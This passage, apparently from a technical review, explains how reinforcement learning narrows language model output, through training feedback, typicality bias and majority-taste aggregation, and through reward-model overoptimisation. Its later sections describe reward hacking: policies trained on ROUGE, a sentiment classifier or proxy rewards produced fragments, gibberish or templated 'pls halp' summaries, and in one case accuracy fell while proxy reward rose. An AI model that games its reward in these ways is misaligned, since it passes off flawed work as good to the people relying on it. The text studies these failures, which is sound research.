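With equal weights on the bonus and the KL penalty, the reference ratio of 15 to 1 shrinks to its square root, about 3.9 to 1. But the bonus also makes rare bad answers more likely, and only their lower reward counteracts this. When rewards differ, the ratio still depends exponentially on the gap between them.

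### Feedback during training

The target describes the end of a perfect training run. Real runs stop earlier, and the way the policy changes during training can narrow the text by itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses these changes in a simplified policy that chooses directly among a few complete answers.

The policy has an adjustable number $z_i$, called a logit, for each answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Without a KL penalty, the average reward is $\bar R = \sum_j p_j R_j$, and its slope with respect to one logit is

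$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(R_i - \bar R)$$

Training therefore moves each answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Probability is a factor because the policy trains on answers it samples itself, and an answer that is three times as likely appears three times as often in those samples.

Suppose there are two correct answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.2. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.8. The logits change at these rates:

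| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.12 |
| Rare correct | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

The common correct answer becomes more likely relative to the rare one, even though both receive the same reward. One such step raises the common answer's probability from 60% to 64%. The rare answer's probability falls slightly, to 19.7%, because its logit rises too little to offset the larger rise in the common answer's logit.

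Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio between answers grows exponentially. Collapse is inevitable for this simplified policy, but when the rewards are equal, the ratio grows more slowly than exponentially. As the wrong answer disappears, the average reward approaches 1, so the advantages of both correct answers approach zero and the policy changes more slowly. Solving the equations for this example shows that when the wrong answer has fallen to 2%, the common correct answer is at 87% and the rare one at 11%, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1, up from 3 to 1. The ratio eventually reaches 34 to 1, but that takes about twenty times as much further training.

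They also claim that a KL penalty makes no difference to this result, but the objective they analyse has no KL term. Adding one favours the rare answer, because the penalty lowers the reward for the common answer, whose probability has risen, and raises it for the rare one, whose probability has fallen. When their probabilities are 87% and 11%, the net benefit to the rare answer is 0.94β, where β is the penalty's weight. With β = 0.1, this is enough to start moving the ratio back towards 3 to 1. With β = 0.001, the logit of the common answer still rises about seven times as fast as that of the rare one. A weak penalty would restore the ratio only after a very long run.

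The feedback comes from combining the update rule with an objective that rewards all correct answers equally. A rule that moved each logit by the advantage alone would raise both correct answers' logits by 0.2 and leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Sinha and colleagues propose a similar correction, dividing each reward by the probability of the answer. Unlike this policy's answers, a language model's answers share parameters, so training on one rhyming poem makes other rhyming poems more likely. This could either spread the gains among similar answers or speed up the loss of unusual ones.

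### An experiment with two correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues ran a test close to the equal-reward example. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random and answer in a set format. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several random seeds and values of β between 0.001 and 0.03. Most runs reached nearly the maximum reward, but all except one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only 1s or only 2s.

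Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was also the more likely answer before training. GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for the argument about the target distribution, but a run that produces only ones has gone beyond the target unless the untrained model almost never wrote 2. The target for equal rewards preserves the original ratio, so if the untrained model had written 1 in 80% of its valid answers, the target would also have 80% ones and 20% twos. GX-Chen and colleagues don't state how often it wrote each answer before training.

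The split between 1 and 2 also suggests that the runs overshot. If most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, then some ended on 2. The target share of ones is the same for every seed and every β, so it can't be close to 100% in one run and close to zero in another. The runs that settled on 2 must have moved away from the target, probably because 2 happened to gain an early lead that the feedback then enlarged. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the feedback during training than for a narrow target. With GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, which adjusts the rewards so that all good answers have equal probability in the target, the model kept producing both numbers in many runs.

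They found much less narrowing in a more realistic test with a learned reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on 10,000 real user conversations and evaluated it on creative prompts from NoveltyBench, with ten answers to each. RLOO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, raised the average training reward from 10.9 to 15.6. The average number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.88, well within the margin of error. Similarity between sentence embeddings rose slightly, but the wording became more varied, with EAD rising from 0.41 to 0.51. The run made only three passes through the data, so it may have stopped far from its target. Still, it shows that learned reward can rise a lot without a large loss of variety.

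### Narrowing under verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards don't depend on human taste, so they allow a cleaner test of whether the objective or its training rule can narrow text. If variety falls during training on them, neither raters nor earlier fine-tuning can have caused that drop.

Much of the evidence uses Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

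$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent pattern in which training makes a model more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt (Pass@1) but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts (Pass@k for larger $k$).

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked this pattern over the course of training in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem in each round and no KL penalty. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

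Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is about one in $10^{15}$. Further updates on that problem can't noticeably improve Pass@256, but they keep concentrating probability on the solutions the model writes most often. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, Pass@256 on the difficult benchmarks rose above that of the original model. They also found that ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but that more problems went from solvable to unsolved.

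Pass@k measures variety only indirectly. If a model used to solve a problem once in 100 attempts and now solves it once in 1,000, Pass@256 for that problem falls from 92% to 23%, while Pass@1 hardly changes. Pass@k can also stay near 100% when the model drops every correct solution except one.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measure the variety of correct answers directly. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem with several solutions each, including graph colouring, algebra and short Python programs. The checking program reports whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents, so a change of wording doesn't count as a new solution. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, their diversity score is

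$$1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

This score is the chance that two correct answers drawn at random use different solutions. In the earlier example with two correct answers, it would fall from 0.375 at the original ratio of 3 to 1 to about 0.20 at the later ratio of nearly 8 to 1. Because the score is calculated only from correct answers, training can't lower it just by removing wrong ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on each of the five kinds of problem, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest drop was in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterward, depending on the method. The same pattern appeared in smaller models.

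Their explanation agrees with the feedback account. They show that concentration comes from learning on the policy's own samples, and that a reward of 1 for every correct answer does not itself favour it. Rare solutions also become harder to recover. A solution with a 1% probability is missing from a group of 16 attempts 85% of the time, and nothing in the group then directly reinforces it.

Finished models from the leading developers are narrow on ModeBench too. On the first three difficulty levels, they answered 99.1% of the questions correctly but had an average diversity score of 0.232. The most varied of the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters answered 27.3% correctly and had a diversity score of 0.570. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, coloured the graph correctly in all 1,024 attempts at 128 problems, but its eight attempts at each problem produced an average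 of 1.16 different colourings. Like the other tests of finished models, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also varied the KL penalty while training Qwen2.5-0.5B. Here a larger β did preserve more diversity, as the target distribution implies and contrary to what Kirk and colleagues found with summaries. It usually came at the cost of fewer solved problems. The penalty worked best on the Python and recipe-planning problems, where the original model already had a wide range of solutions to preserve.

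## The view that human preferences favour familiar text and majority taste

One explanation for the narrowing is that raters tend to choose familiar text, and that a single reward learned from many raters favours the majority's taste. A reward model that predicted raters' choices accurately would pass both tendencies on to the policy. When β is small, even slight preferences would have a large effect, because a slightly higher score makes an answer much more probable.

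### A reward for familiarity

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the term "typicality bias" for the preference for familiar, predictable text. They base the idea on psychological research suggesting that people come to like what they have encountered often and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. For example, someone choosing between two equally good poems about goldfish may pick the one that sounds more like other poems.

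They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The log-probability under the reference model stands for how typical an answer is, and α sets how many reward points raters give for it. Putting this reward into the formula for the target distribution gives

$$G(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}\; e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

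The reference probability now counts twice, through the KL penalty and through the reward. For two equally good answers, the quality terms cancel, so the target odds are the reference odds raised to the power 1 + α/β. With the illustrative values α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. If the reference model is twice as likely to write one poem as another equally good one, the target makes it $2^6 = 64$ times as likely, whereas without the bias it would stay twice as likely.

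### How the researchers estimated the bias

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, an Nvidia preference data set that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a pretrained model assigned the higher likelihood tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A lead in likelihood of one standard deviation multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47, giving it about a 59% chance. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

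In a simpler check on four preference data sets, five pretrained models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one between 52% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The estimates are in different units from the 0.5 in the worked example, so the similar numbers do not imply similar effects. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 40-token poem, the whole-answer figure is 40 times the average, so the equivalent α is 40 times smaller, about 0.014. At β = 0.1, the power is then 1.14, and odds of 2 to 1 become only 2.2 to 1. The change is smaller still for longer answers. With a β of 0.001, however, even an α of 0.014 would be important.

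The bias could still greatly change the mix of kinds of poem, even though it would give a likely wording little advantage over similar wordings. Suppose the reference model writes rhyming poems and free verse equally often, but the rhyming poems are typically one standard deviation more predictable word by word. The HelpSteer estimate implies that this difference multiplies their odds of winning a comparison by 1.42. At β = 0.1, the target raises this factor to the tenth power, so rhyming poems outnumber free verse by about 33 to 1 and make up 97% of the total.

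### Taste or unmeasured quality

The fitted α measures taste only if the two answers in each pair were equally good in every respect related to likelihood. Two equally correct answers may still differ in how clear or complete they are, or in how closely they match what the user asked for. Garbled sentences are unlikely under any good language model, and raters have good reason to mark them down. Length may matter too, since later words are often easier to predict from earlier ones and raters often like detail.

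If likelihood is only correlated with these qualities, α captures part of the true quality that the correctness rating missed. Two answers of equal true quality would then get equal scores, and their odds would stay at 2 to 1. Training would still move the policy towards likely text, but mostly because likely text was better on average.

Several findings suggest that taste is only part of the explanation. One of the four data sets in the simpler check, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's preferences, so the pattern doesn't require human psychology, though GPT-4 may have learned the same taste from people. Jiang and colleagues found that perplexity tracked human ratings less closely among answers of similar quality. That would be expected if quality explains some of the link, although correlations also tend to shrink when quality varies little. HelpSteer's correctness ratings also suit factual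 answers better than poems or jokes, and equally good answers are most common in creative writing.

Typicality bias also explains narrow text better than unnatural text. A preference for familiar text should push models towards character names that are common in ordinary fiction. The name Leo might fit this explanation, but few people are called Elara. For the bias to favour a name like Elara, the reference model would already have to assign it a high probability, perhaps because of earlier fine-tuning.

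The evidence therefore supports a link between likelihood and preference, but it doesn't show how much of that link is due to taste. A direct test would train one policy on the ordinary reward and another on a reward with the familiarity bonus removed, then compare the variety and quality of their text. Taste can't be the only cause of narrowing, because d'Aliberti and colleagues also found narrowing under verifiable rewards, with no raters involved.

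### What Verbalized Sampling recovered

Zhang and colleagues also propose Verbalized Sampling, a way to get varied answers from a model without retraining it. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a single joke five times, it gave the same one each time, about a coffee that went to the police because it "got mugged". Asking for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different jokes.

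They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. When asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke. When asked for several jokes with probabilities, it gives a typical set of jokes, which can differ from one another. They prove that such a response could reproduce the reference distribution exactly, but the proof assumes that the model states the right probabilities and doesn't show that real models do so.

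The experiments covered poems, stories and jokes from models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One measure worked like the SBERT score but used a different embedding model. In a separate study, 30 people per task rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Measure | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
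| Poems | Embeddings | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Poems | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Embeddings | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Stories | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Embeddings | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Jokes | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced most of the improvement in all three tasks, according to the embedding measure. Human ratings showed the same pattern for jokes, but for poems and stories people saw little difference until the request mentioned probabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, rated the answers with probabilities lower in quality than single answers, by about one point out of 100 for poems and jokes and three for stories. Zhang and colleagues report that the method recovered 66.8% of the pretrained model's diversity.

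*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from asking a model for probabilities along with its list of answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers to simple questions, its coverage score was 89.8% for a plain list and 84.3% when the same request also asked for probabilities. Coverage was 68.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, which goes in the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message). A plain request in the system prompt scored 68.1%, so the position of the request mattered far more than the probabilities.

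The prompting results show that a narrowed model can still produce much of the variety it seems to have lost. They are little evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing, since asking for several different answers should increase variety whatever the cause. The method also increased variety in models that had been through SFT but not yet preference training.

### One reward for raters who disagree

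Suppose 60% of raters always prefer rhyming poems about goldfish and 40% always prefer free verse. A reward model trained on their pooled choices scores rhyme ln 1.5 (about 0.41) points higher, which predicts the 60% share exactly. It would learn the same difference if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose rhyme six times in ten, because the pooled choices don't show whether raters disagree with each other or are each undecided.

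Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, treat this as a problem in social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In their analysis, the raters' odds, which the target raises to the power 1/β, describe how preferences are split across the population.

If 60% of people prefer rhyming poems and 40% prefer free verse, the preference odds are 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1 and a reference model equally likely to write either, the policy's odds of rhyming become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, so it writes rhyming poems about 98% of the time. With an 80% majority, that share would be 99.9999%. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and at 0.01 the exponent rises from 10 to 100.

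This calculation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled choices, that training reaches its target, that the prompt contains no clue to the reader's taste, and that the reference model writes rhyming and free-verse poems equally often. If the reference model instead wrote 58 free-verse poems for every rhyming one, the target would be an even split between the two.

Slocum and colleagues also argue that training would make a model use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people had no strong preference between them. This happens only if people prefer one word at least slightly and β is small. If 51% of raters prefer one word and the reference model uses both equally often, the target uses the preferred word 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

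When there are three or more kinds of answer, the kind that a learned reward scores highest may not be the majority's favourite. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that a reward learned from pooled raters in effect follows the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option credit for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60% of raters rank rhyme first, free verse second and haiku last, while 40% rank free verse first, haiku second and rhyme last. Per 100 raters, rhyme beats a rival 120 times, free verse 140 times and haiku 40 times, so free verse scores highest although most raters prefer rhyme.

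If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry model scores free verse about 0.3 points above rhyme. If the reference model is equally likely to write either, training at β = 0.1 makes about 95% of the poems free verse, although 60% of people prefer rhyme. The single reward wrongly predicts that most people would choose free verse over rhyme, and training amplifies this error.

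### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for cases in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They compare the target with what they call a preference matching policy, which gives each answer the share that the reward implies:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

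For the 60/40 split, this policy would write 60% rhyming poems. The ordinary objective generally does not produce that share, even at β = 1 with a perfect reward model, because its target also contains the reference probabilities. If the reference model writes rhyme only 10% of the time, the odds of rhyme are 1/9 times 1.5, or 1 to 6, so rhyming poems make up about 14% of the output even though the majority prefers them. The amplification that Slocum and colleagues describe comes from a small β, while the distortion that Xiao and colleagues describe comes from a lopsided reference model.

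Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see how unevenly real reference models divide probability between answers. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one.

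These comparisons are between exact texts, not opinions. A particular long answer recommending tea may be a billion times less likely than a particular short one recommending coffee, yet the model may recommend tea half the time because it can phrase that advice in so many ways. The measurements therefore don't establish that the models heavily favoured some opinions over others.

The reference model also keeps the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy term whose optimum is the preference matching policy, OPT-1.3B stopped producing natural text. Its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model had not learned to score them reliably. The researchers then applied the entropy term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model.

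### When a policy should mirror the split

If 60% of readers prefer rhymed poems and 40% prefer unrhymed ones, whether a model should write them in the same proportions depends on how people will use it. When each reader gets one poem and the model has no information about them, always writing rhyme pleases 60% of readers. Matching the split pleases only 52% on average, since $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. But always writing rhyme disappoints the same 40% every time.

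If each reader gets two poems and needs to like only one, the mirroring policy becomes the better one. Two independent draws from it please 76% of readers, while two rhyming poems still please 60%. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about hard problems. If 60% of preferred solutions use one geometric technique and the problem requires another, a policy that always follows the majority will fail however many attempts it gets.

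Mirroring is also the natural goal when a model stands in for a population. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know how many of its customers would choose a vegan dish over a meat one. Skobelev and colleagues tested four chat models on questions from three large social surveys. For three of them, two answers to the same question were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as answers from two human respondents. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four models came close to the human level, so they were able to represent the spread of opinion.

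Mirroring the split between raters is worse than amplifying the majority when the disagreement consists of mistakes. If 60% of raters choose a correct answer and 40% carelessly choose a wrong one, a policy that copies the split is wrong 40% of the time. Amplifying the majority cancels out individual errors, as a vote does. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in their preference data set, HH-RLHF, and note that much of it may be noise. They found that their training method worked best at a setting between standard training and full proportionality. Asking the same raters about the same pairs again would help separate noise from taste, because people with a settled preference should usually repeat their choice.

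## The view that errors in the reward model push text toward tics and templates

A reward model's scores can also differ from the preferences of the people whose choices it learned from. It may score an answer higher for an opening phrase, a bulleted list or a particular word that those people did not care about, and training reinforces these features just as it would if people had preferred them. Unlike typicality bias, such an error can make expressions that were rare before training common in a policy's answers.

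### How selection favours overrated answers

Suppose a poem's score is its true quality plus a random error. Over all poems the errors average zero, but among the highest-scoring poems they don't, because a poem gets to the top partly by being good and partly by being overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case in which quality $Q$ and error $E$ are independent and normally distributed. If both have an average of zero, the expected quality of a poem with score $s$ is

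$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

With a variance of 1 for quality and 0.25 for error, 80% of a high score is quality and 20% is error. The best of 16 poems scores 1.97 on average, of which 0.39 is error. The best of 1,000 scores 3.62, of which 0.72 is error, so picking from more poems gives a better poem with a more inflated score.

Quality never falls under these assumptions, so training can make answers worse only if some errors are larger or more systematic. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model writes a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. Suppose, for illustration, that the spurious score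 is 1 for the bad answer and 0 for the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the bad answer has the highest reward.

On the reference model's own answers, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.82, so a routine check would find little wrong. But the target distribution changes as β falls:

| | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
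| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Target, β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Target, β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The average reward rises at every step, but quality rises at first and then falls below its starting point. By the last row, most of the variety is gone too, and the dominant answer is one the reference model hardly ever wrote.

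### An error that pays on every prompt

Some errors in the reward model affect only one answer. If it overrates one odd line in response to a prompt about a goldfish, the policy gains only when it gets that prompt and writes that line. An error tied to a surface feature, such as a stock opening, can raise the score on any prompt, so training repeatedly pushes the policy's parameters in the same direction.

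Suppose a reward model overvalues a phrase by 0.2 points and the reference model uses it in 1% of its answers. If answers with and without the phrase are otherwise equally good, the target at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{0.2/0.05} = e^4$, or about 55. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 55:99, so the phrase appears in about 36% of answers. At β = 0.1 it would appear in 7%, and at β = 0.01 in practically all of them.

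An error of this size is hard to detect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it makes the reward model predict that 55% of people will prefer an answer with the phrase when people are evenly divided. In only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs does one answer contain the phrase and the other not, so the error would hardly change the reward model's accuracy on a test set.

Errors on separate features can together produce a template. Suppose the reward model overvalues an enthusiastic opening, a bold heading and a closing offer of help by 0.2 points each, and each appears in 1% of answers before training. At β = 0.01, nearly every answer from the target distribution includes all three.

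However, a moderate error does not necessarily narrow the text. When a phrase goes from 1% to 36% of answers, the chance that exactly one of two random answers contains it rises from 2% to 46%. This makes the answers less natural but, in this one respect, more varied. Further increases make the answers more alike only once the phrase is in more than half of them.

Not every error in the reward model matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks all the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring of any number of answers does no harm.

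If a policy uses the same phrases and formats for every prompt, variety across prompts should fall. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, variety across prompts fell for the smallest OPT model but not for the largest, which lost variety only among summaries of the same post. A template shared across prompts can't explain the largest model's loss, although a single tic might be too small for their measures to detect.

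### The first cases

Researchers ran into this problem with automatic scores before learned rewards for text became common. ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) first trained a model to imitate human summaries of news articles, then used reinforcement learning to raise its ROUGE score. The score on single words rose from 38.3 to 41.2, but readers' average readability rating fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10.

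One summary of a Formula 1 article ended in fragments, including "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.0 on shared single words, while the imitation model's more readable summary of the same article scored 41.6. When Paulus and colleagues rewarded shared word pairs instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. Training on ROUGE and imitation together solved most of the problem. Readability was 7.04 and the ROUGE score was 39.9, both higher than with imitation alone.

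Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found a more extreme case with a learned scorer. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages of fiction, using a reward from a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to recognise positive text. Without a KL penalty, the model continued three unrelated passages with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such output an average 99.97% probability of being positive.

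The lack of a KL penalty and errors in the reward model probably both contributed to this result. Without the penalty, training on even a perfect reward would push the policy toward a single best continuation for each passage, as Korbak and colleagues argue. But it would not have led to gibberish, or to the same gibberish for every passage. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, the policy still wrote gibberish, though it was slightly more varied.

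A separate experiment by the same group shows how errors can come from the labellers instead. They trained GPT-2 on people's choices between summaries, and it learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded copying.

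A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies against the same reward model with different KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human ones. The summaries improved while the policy stayed close to its starting point, but got worse as it moved further away. Eventually the reward model tended to favour the summaries that labellers liked less.

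The most heavily trained policy wrote unnatural summaries that followed much the same template for every post. In its summaries, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair and an employee "stubbornly postponees replacement", each "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of the summaries ended with "pls halp" or a similar plea, though they still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

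That policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point. Choosing the best of $n$ answers gives a divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so moving as far would take about $10^{109}$ answers per post. This helps explain why Kirk and colleagues' best-of-16 sampling, with a divergence of less than 2, narrowed the text so little.

### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring how quality changes as training continues requires many human judgements, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

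They measured how far each policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy before optimisation. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The first term is the early gain, and the second is a loss that eventually outweighs it. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2 (invented values), the score would peak at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, it would fall to 1.16.

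Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. They interpret $a$ as the effect of ordinary random error, which makes gains smaller than the proxy predicts. They attribute $b$ mainly to failures on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

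Larger proxies and more comparisons raised gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. The KL penalty mainly kept the policy from moving as far, much as ending training early would, and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

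The design leaves out human labellers' mistakes. The gold and proxy models were both based on GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that the comparison could not reveal. These curves measure only quality, so they don't show whether the text became less varied as the gold score fell.

### What later work has revised

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that DPO, which uses no separate reward model, also makes answers worse when the policy moves too far from its starting point. It also cites Wolf and colleagues, who found that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time. The formula for reinforcement learning also implies diminishing gains. If $k$ rounds of training with a new reward model each cover an equal part of the distance, the final gold score is $b\,d\ln k$ higher than with one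 round, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, $K$ is the maximum KL divergence allowed in training, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt is $p$, which reflects how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The limit arises because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate much on the best answers, and a limited set of comparisons isn't enough to identify which answers are best.

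Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the data limit by only about 10%. With 300,000 comparisons, moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 13 could not raise the limit any further.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The square-root formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a method that reweights the reference model's answers by their scores, so they don't directly test reinforcement learning.

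Aouad and colleagues' theory also shows that quality can level off instead of declining when the proxy is well designed. Whether quality falls depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on methods that select among answers after training. They found four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

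*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. On 84 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

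### Length, format and favourite words

A reward model can learn to reward length even if labellers don't care about it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so labellers who prefer informative answers will also choose longer ones on average. The reward model may then reward length directly, and the policy can increase its reward by padding its answers.

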